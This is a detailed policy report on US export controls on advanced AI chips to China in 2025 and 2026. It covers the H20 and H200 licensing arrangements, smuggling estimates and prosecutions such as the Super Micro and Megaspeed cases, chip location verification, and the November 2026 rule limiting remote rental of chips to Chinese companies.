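Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, mostly for chips and component orders that it couldn't use elsewhere. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government would grant the licenses. The reversal came during trade talks with China, so the restrictions were now part of a commercial negotiation, although BIS had once refused to weaken them for commercial reasons.

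In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the newly licensed chips, the H20 and AMD's MI308. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

Lawyers saw two problems with the government taking a percentage of chip revenue. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court applied the constitutional ban strictly in 1998, when it struck down a harbor charge on exports. The charge rose with the value of the cargo, so the Court treated it as a tax rather than payment for the use of the harbor. A percentage of chip revenue also rises with value, and it is even harder to name a service it pays for.

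The administration's better defense is that the chips were made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, so they might never be exported from a US state. It could also answer that the companies had agreed to pay, but this is a weak defense if they couldn't get a license any other way. No court settled the question. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they wanted the licenses.

The arrangement raised little money, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million. By then the US government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

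### The rule of January 15, 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would receive 25 percent. BIS followed with a rule on January 15, 2026. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The Institute for Progress had wanted BIS to add memory bandwidth as a measure because of the H20.

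| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia GB200 | About 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and it seems to have chosen the limits to fit the MI325X. Nine months earlier, the government had stopped Nvidia from selling even the H20 freely.

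An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to certify several things:

- The sale will not delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- An independent laboratory based in the United States will test the chips there before export. The lab may test a sample from each batch.
- The chips are not for military or intelligence users, and no such user will get remote access.
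- The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers. The exporter must also list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The January rule thus depends on the kind of end-use checks in China that BIS had distrusted in 2022, and Chinese companies have to carry out many of them. BIS promised to verify the certifications routinely, but it would need the Chinese authorities' cooperation to inspect a data center in China.

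Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applications to ship an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, or to ship one to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial.

### The cap in chips

The rule also limits an exporter's sales to China based on its US sales. For each chip, the total TPP of its shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half that of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. In its explanation of the rule, BIS counts shipments instead of TPP, but this makes no difference for a single chip model.

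If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to US customers, with a combined TPP of 15.8 billion, it could ship up to 500,000 H200s to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion. Another million US sales would allow another 500,000.

The cap counts US sales from the day the chip first shipped, so an older chip that sold well starts with a large allowance. The allowance stops growing when US customers move on to newer chips. Repeating Nvidia's H20 strategy would be pointless, because a chip designed only for China would have no US sales and therefore no allowance.

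The cap only stops an exporter from selling a particular chip mainly to China, and a very popular chip could still go there in large numbers. It does not keep China's computing power below half of America's, and the GB200s and GB300s that US companies also buy don't count toward the cap.

### The 25 percent tariff

The chips must be shipped to China from the United States, so they first have to be imported, which is when the government collects its 25 percent. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on chips whose specifications closely match those in the BIS rule, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The duty exempts chips imported to build up the US technology industry, such as those for American data centers, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

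The tariff is legally safer than the 15 percent arrangement because Congress has given the president wide power to tax imports for national security, and a tariff is not a license fee. But the chips now pass through the United States and are exported from a US state, which weakens the best defense of the earlier payment. A challenger could argue that a duty aimed at goods bound for China is an export tax collected at import.

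### What Washington approved and what arrived

License decisions are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish them. The records cover December 2025 through May 2026 and include Nvidia and AMD chips. The best figures for later stages come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

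| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| Commerce approved | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Delivered to large internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each for "several" |

If the approved chips were all H200s, they would have about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Under the 50 percent cap, exporters would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the same chips in the United States to sell that many, and 6.8 million to sell everything they asked for. By Epoch AI's conversion, the approved chips would also contain enough high-bandwidth memory for about 430,000 B300s. Using that much memory is hard to reconcile with the promise not to delay US orders, unless much of it was already in stock.

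The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, the former US official who compared Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, called this "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had carried out a serious security review (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list only after they had received their licenses (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

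Commerce replied that the January rule sets significant security requirements, but its review may have been hurried. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing was also restricting imports, so approval from Washington was not enough. Kessler told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". Large Chinese buyers received their first substantial deliveries over the following months. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. This may explain the stockpile in Hong Kong, which counts as China under US export rules but has its own customs border with the mainland.

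The size of the stockpile is doubtful. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, that would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in other quarters or not yet counted chips awaiting delivery. The Reuters figure could also be too high. Even on Nvidia's numbers, the 25 percent tariff would have brought in up to $600 million in that quarter, far more than the H20 arrangement ever did.

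On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang a week earlier, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume. She did not give a reason. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips. Reuters had reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

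### An export program and a withdrawn draft

The administration also wanted to sell more American AI to friendly countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications for a particular country or region. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing, such as loans and loan guarantees.

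A place in the program does not replace an export license. It could still change the negotiations, because a government that buys a whole package becomes a customer of several American companies at once. The government also has more to lose if Washington later withholds a license for one part.

In early 2026, BIS came close to replacing case-by-case negotiation with a general rule. The draft it sent to the White House in February would have sorted chip exports into tiers, reportedly with stricter conditions for larger clusters. Objections from the US AI industry helped to defeat it within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Rules based on cluster size would have addressed one complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, since a Polish company and a German one would have faced the same conditions for the same number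 of chips. But companies would still have needed permission to sell to close allies.

### Two bills to restrain the president

Congress tried to limit the president's freedom to approve sales to China. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included a version in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law in December. Under the January rule, which adopted part of the idea, exporters are asked to certify that US customers will not have to wait. Commerce judges the exporters' evidence, and US customers do not get the legal claim to the chips that the bill would have given them.

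Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump approved sales of the H200. The bill would treat chips somewhat like weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), Commerce would have to notify Congress before licensing the sale to an adversary of any chip at least as capable as the H20. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would then have 30 days to review the license and could try to block it.

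The House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026 (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and, according to ArcaMax, endorsed a post that said it would hamper Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

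Past arms sales suggest that AI OVERWATCH would stop few chip sales. Congress can block an arms sale by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, and no such resolution has ever stopped a sale. The bill's requirement to notify Congress could matter more. Mast published the H200 approvals months after Commerce had granted them. Under his bill, members would have known, while they could still object, that Tencent was about to receive a license.

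### The argument over selling to China

Huang and the administration argued that selling chips keeps the world on American technology, because a Chinese company that buys Nvidia's chips keeps using CUDA and gives Huawei neither money nor useful experience. Huang said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). When BIS issued the January rule, Kessler similarly said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem".

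In May, Mast compared the chips to fighter jets, saying the United States refuses to sell China the F-35 because it does not want China to be its military equal, not because it wants Lockheed to fail (The Star, *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make*, 2026). At a hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could greatly help China's AI industry and military (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026).

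The comparison with jets leaves out that Alibaba and Tencent would use most of these chips for ordinary business. But the case for selling has a larger flaw in assuming that Chinese companies can choose their chips freely. Beijing was reportedly willing to let them have some H200s for training while telling them to prefer Chinese chips for running models. On those terms, Huawei keeps a protected market, and Chinese developers get American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. Selling a limited number of H200s would then help China considerably in training better models while doing little to keep it dependent on Nvidia.

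The argument is stronger in the Gulf. Governments there are free to buy from anyone, and American companies were to operate most of the chips, so US law would apply to the operator as well as the seller. But Huawei could not have supplied anything close to 100,000 chips as good as the GB300, so the United States could insist on strict security terms without losing the customer.

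## 2023 to 2026: smuggled chips and enforcement

Some Chinese buyers have obtained controlled chips without a US license. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) estimated that smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. Later estimates run to hundreds of thousands. These estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rented in other countries. Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026.

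### How many chips

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. Its model covers two routes: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of the order on to China. The estimate comes from running the model repeatedly with random values drawn from a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies.

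They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s. This is weak support, since sellers can exaggerate and several may be offering the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how much AI compute was smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first method adds up the publicly alleged cases, discounts them for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scales the result up to account for undiscovered cases, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all AI compute in China.

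The first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If the known cases involved 100,000 chips, the total would be a million at 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent.

Even the known cases are uncertain. Two cases, involving the California server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on the full amount in either. The similarity between the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates is also weak evidence that either is accurate, because Epoch AI took parts of its resale model from CNAS.

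The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (November 2026), which put the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, excluding those Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into up to 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. At the 1.9 kilowatts per chip implied by TrendForce's estimate for a GB300 server, the total would be about 770,000 newer and faster chips. Either way, China would have received at least as much smuggled computing power as there is in Colossus 2.

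| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (about 466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| SemiAnalysis | Not stated; published November 2026 | Over 1.5 GW (roughly 1.5 to 2 million H100-equivalents) | None given |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips account for about 3 percent of global AI compute. Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, is therefore roughly right for the world's supply, but it understates the chips' importance to China.

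### Testing the trade statistics

SemiAnalysis sells access to the supply-chain model behind its figure, and many of its sources are private. Outsiders can check only the public part of its case, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) bases on customs records.

China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sent them. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to Shanghai, China counts an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia.

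The mismatch shows that many servers reach China indirectly, but lawful trade produces it too. For example, exporters have to send licensed H200s through the United States, so a Taiwanese server containing them would also widen the gap. The ratio of 75 is large partly because Taiwan ships few servers to China directly.

The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no license. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and use prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. For Malaysia and Indonesia, they divide the total value of the servers by the number of units and get $350,000 to $450,000 each, with a steep rise in 2026. They argue that only AI hardware costs that much.

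The price fits a smuggling order described by CNAS, in which one smuggler reportedly handled 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. That is $50,000 per chip, or $400,000 for a server with eight. Eight H200s at an illustrative $30,000 each would come to only $240,000. But the average could be misleading if customs officials count a whole rack as one unit, because a few racks worth millions of dollars would raise the average for many cheap servers. Ordinary memory also became much more expensive in 2026, though that alone would be very unlikely to bring a normal server to $400,000.

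A shipment's high price is better evidence that it contains AI servers than of where they will end up. Malaysia has large data centers that lawfully buy AI servers, so expensive shipments there are weak evidence of smuggling to China unless similar servers then appear in China's import records. Nanos and colleagues say that many do, and estimate the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

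At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. These would draw about 0.4 gigawatts if each chip used as much power as a GB300. Even if all the money was spent on restricted AI servers, the public figures for 2026 would account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest may have arrived earlier or by other routes. SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but only its paying subscribers can see the details.

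*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, gives a smaller number, based on comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. The same cautions apply, since the category includes ordinary servers and Malaysian-made servers may have reached China through a third country.

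Based on the combined evidence, the total is likely in the hundreds of thousands of chips. The SemiAnalysis figure could be right, especially since it includes most of 2026, but outsiders can't confirm it from what the firm has published.

### Prosecutions

US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to the Department of Justice (2026). By far the largest case concerns Super Micro. In March 2026, the department announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager; and Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the three used a pass-through company to divert servers to China and deceived inspectors with false documents and staged equipment.

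The indictment values the scheme at $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts into about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025, which is roughly 16,000 chips at the same average price. But it also alleges that most of the pass-through company's other servers went there, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the servers sent to China.

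Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

The other US cases on Epoch AI's list are much smaller. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. The ALX Solutions case involves about 1,600 H100s, and the Janford Realtor case involves 400 A100s. In a larger case, prosecutors in Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

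### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Between 2023 and late 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI bases its entry on the difference of 50,000, but some of those chips could have been in storage or in transit, so it models the number that went to China as anywhere from zero to all 50,000.

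The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to it. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which both departments confirmed on November 17, 2026.

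The reason the case moved is less clear. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report based partly on unnamed officials. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed the BIS agents to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed the company to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet, and Kessler reportedly told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. This doesn't prove that the email caused the transfer, and a criminal case would normally go to the Justice Department anyway.

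Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia. A year later, its police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed an offense but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore also complained that it had received little help from Washington, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

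In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls on Nvidia chips. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

At the start of December, prosecutors had still announced no charges in the Megaspeed investigation. On December 8 they added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao arranged shipments to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Shao is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed,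 which denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to count its chips. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

The new indictment also means that Epoch AI's list may count some chips twice. The list has Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but some of the Super Micro servers may have gone to China on Megaspeed's behalf.

### BIS's resources

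According to CNAS, BIS had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025 and spent about $55 million of it on enforcement. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth 13 times the bureau's whole budget. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals. It supported the White House's request to raise the budget to $313 million for fiscal year 2026, and argued that fines would probably cover the cost.

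The Commerce and Justice departments point out that penalties in export cases of all kinds have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. The increase shows that the government is punishing violators more heavily when it catches them, but it doesn't measure what share are caught. CNAS wanted the government to raise that share by paying whistleblowers part of the resulting fine, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and requiring exporters to use approved shipping companies, which would give BIS fewer companies to watch.

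### Location verification

The chips themselves could do some of the checking. In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known location sends a chip a challenge, the chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

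Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip responds in 5 milliseconds. Light travels 1,500 km in that time, so the chip is at most 750 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in southern China, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A response from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay an answer even from a nearby chip. If a chip doesn't reply at all, someone may have smuggled it, or its owner may have unplugged it. The method also relies on nobody copying the chip's secret key. It cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass the test even if a developer in Shanghai were renting it.

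Even with these limits, the checks would help with counting smuggled chips. If exporters had to account for every chip that stopped responding to them, BIS would know where to send its few inspectors, and researchers would no longer have to guess the detection rate by analogy with tax evasion. CNAS suggested that BIS could start without a new law by requiring foreign owners, as a condition of their licenses, to prove periodically that their chips are outside China.

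Nvidia has argued publicly against building kill switches and backdoors into chips, because attackers could exploit them. That is a strong objection to remote shutdown but a weaker one to location checks, which don't require the ability to turn a chip off. Location checks would still add software that has to be secure, and foreign customers might distrust it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill to require tracking, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Foster acknowledged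 that the company had put nothing in writing.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips before anyone exports them or transfers them abroad. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025), lists several that would qualify:

- regular on-site audits or inventories;
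- certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them;
- timed location checks through a trusted server;
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves.

The effect would depend on which of these Commerce accepts. Inspectors can be deceived, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, and certification is only as reliable as the company that signs it. Timed checks rely less on the owner's honesty, but the industry resists them most.

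The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By December 9 it was in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which is now meant to block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

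The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Because the bill's requirement applies to future exports and transfers, it would do little to help find chips already in China.

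## November 2026: licenses for renting chips to Chinese companies

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best chips instead of smuggling them. Until November 2026, US export law put almost no limit on such rentals, largely because of a four-page letter that BIS wrote in January 2009, long before anyone trained a large language model.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The letter answered a question about companies that sold computing power over the internet, then a fairly new business. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) held that such a service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. For the same reason, a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

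BIS kept some limits. A provider that sent controlled software or technical instructions to its customer would be exporting them. A provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. That knowledge must have been rare, since, according to the inquiry, cloud companies can't see which programs their customers run.

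Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reasoning to software. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considers a foreign customer who runs a program on a US server. BIS found that no software is exported, because the customer sends and receives data but doesn't download the program.

This became awkward in October 2022, when BIS began to restrict chips because of the computing power they provide. A developer who trains a model on rented H100s can download the finished weights and no longer needs the chips.

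### Who rented, and how much

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States, according to two people cited in Gardizy's *China's Nvidia Loophole*. The state-owned carrier China Telecom sought a similar deal with other cloud companies. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

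Some of these arrangements were very large. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a $2.5 billion deal in Malaysia that gave ByteDance access to chips through a foreign cloud partner. At Colossus 2's estimated cost per chip, that amount would buy about 31,000 chips.

Nobody has a reliable total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper limit by estimating that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent. Chinese customers had only part of that pool, because OpenAI, Anthropic and many others rent from it too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works from demand instead and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China's whole AI industry, though it acknowledges a good deal of guesswork.

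By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies owned about 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting even a tenth of the rental pool would have nearly doubled the compute they had, adding 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.5 percent of the chips sold.

### How section 744.24 works

BIS released the remote access rule on November 16, 2026. It attached a license requirement to the chips themselves in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, rather than withdrawing the 2009 opinion and declaring that renting out a chip is an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the old position survives in a much narrower form.

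Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. "Chinese companies" is shorthand here for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also covers computers that contain the chips, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

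The EAR defines "knowledge" broadly. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries. This is a change for cloud companies, which in 2009 had no duty to ask where a customer came from.

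Whether § 744.24 applies depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data center is. It applies equally to a data center in Norway, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting exports to data centers in embargoed countries. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the ultimate parent counts. It can't avoid it by renting through a reseller either, because the rule covers indirect access.

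BIS can regulate rentals that begin after a sale because the EAR define an in-country transfer as any change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, even if the item stays in the same rack. When an operator rents a Chinese customer enough chips to cross the threshold, BIS treats that as a transfer, and the operator or owner has to get a license.

The usual allowance for small amounts of US content doesn't apply. A covered US-origin chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, however little of the server's value it represents.

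BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run such systems on a huge scale. It is also hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can often train a language model too, and an operator may be unable to see what its customer is running. The customer could promise to use the chips only for recommendations, but BIS would then have to trust that promise or rely on monitoring that customers may not accept.

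BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on chips for Chinese-owned data centers. For example, an application to ship H200s to a data center that ByteDance owns in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian company that applies to rent the same chips to ByteDance has a chance of approval.

### The threshold in chips and racks

The roughly 760 H100s needed to reach the threshold would fill 95 standard eight-chip servers and make up 0.76 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 in racks of 72 and rates the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000.

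| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million | In servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | About 760 | 95 servers of 8 |
| GB200 | About 40,000 | About 300 | Just over 4 racks |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | About 200 | Just under 3 racks |

An operator could therefore rent two full racks of GB300s to a Chinese company without a license, but not three. At 140 kilowatts each, three racks draw about 0.4 megawatts, compared with 1,246 megawatts for all the computing hardware at Colossus 2. If ByteDance's Malaysian deal involved 31,000 GB200s, it would be about 100 times the threshold.

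A company limited to 760 H100s could repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years at 40 percent of peak speed. The threshold therefore allows enough computing power for research, for serving smaller models and for slowly reproducing older ones, but not for training a very large new model at a single site.

A customer might try to get around the limit by renting at several sites. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a unified whole. Biden's reporting requirement for clusters had counted each data center separately. It is less clear how BIS would treat a Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators and links them with its own software. With a method like DiLoCo,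 which needs little communication between sites, the developer might get useful training out of all 14,000 chips.

It is also unclear whether an operator has to add up the computing power it supplies to all its Chinese customers or can count each customer separately. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" in embargoed countries and in another to computing power for "an entity" there. If each customer counts separately, an operator with ten Chinese tenants could supply ten times as much before reaching the threshold. A careful operator will count them together until BIS says otherwise. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address both the threshold and the counting method in their comments to BIS.

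### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status in the export control system.

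Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license if BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion covers only the country license. Amazon could take delivery of GB200s in Singapore without one, but the rental limit would still apply if it rented five racks of them to ByteDance.

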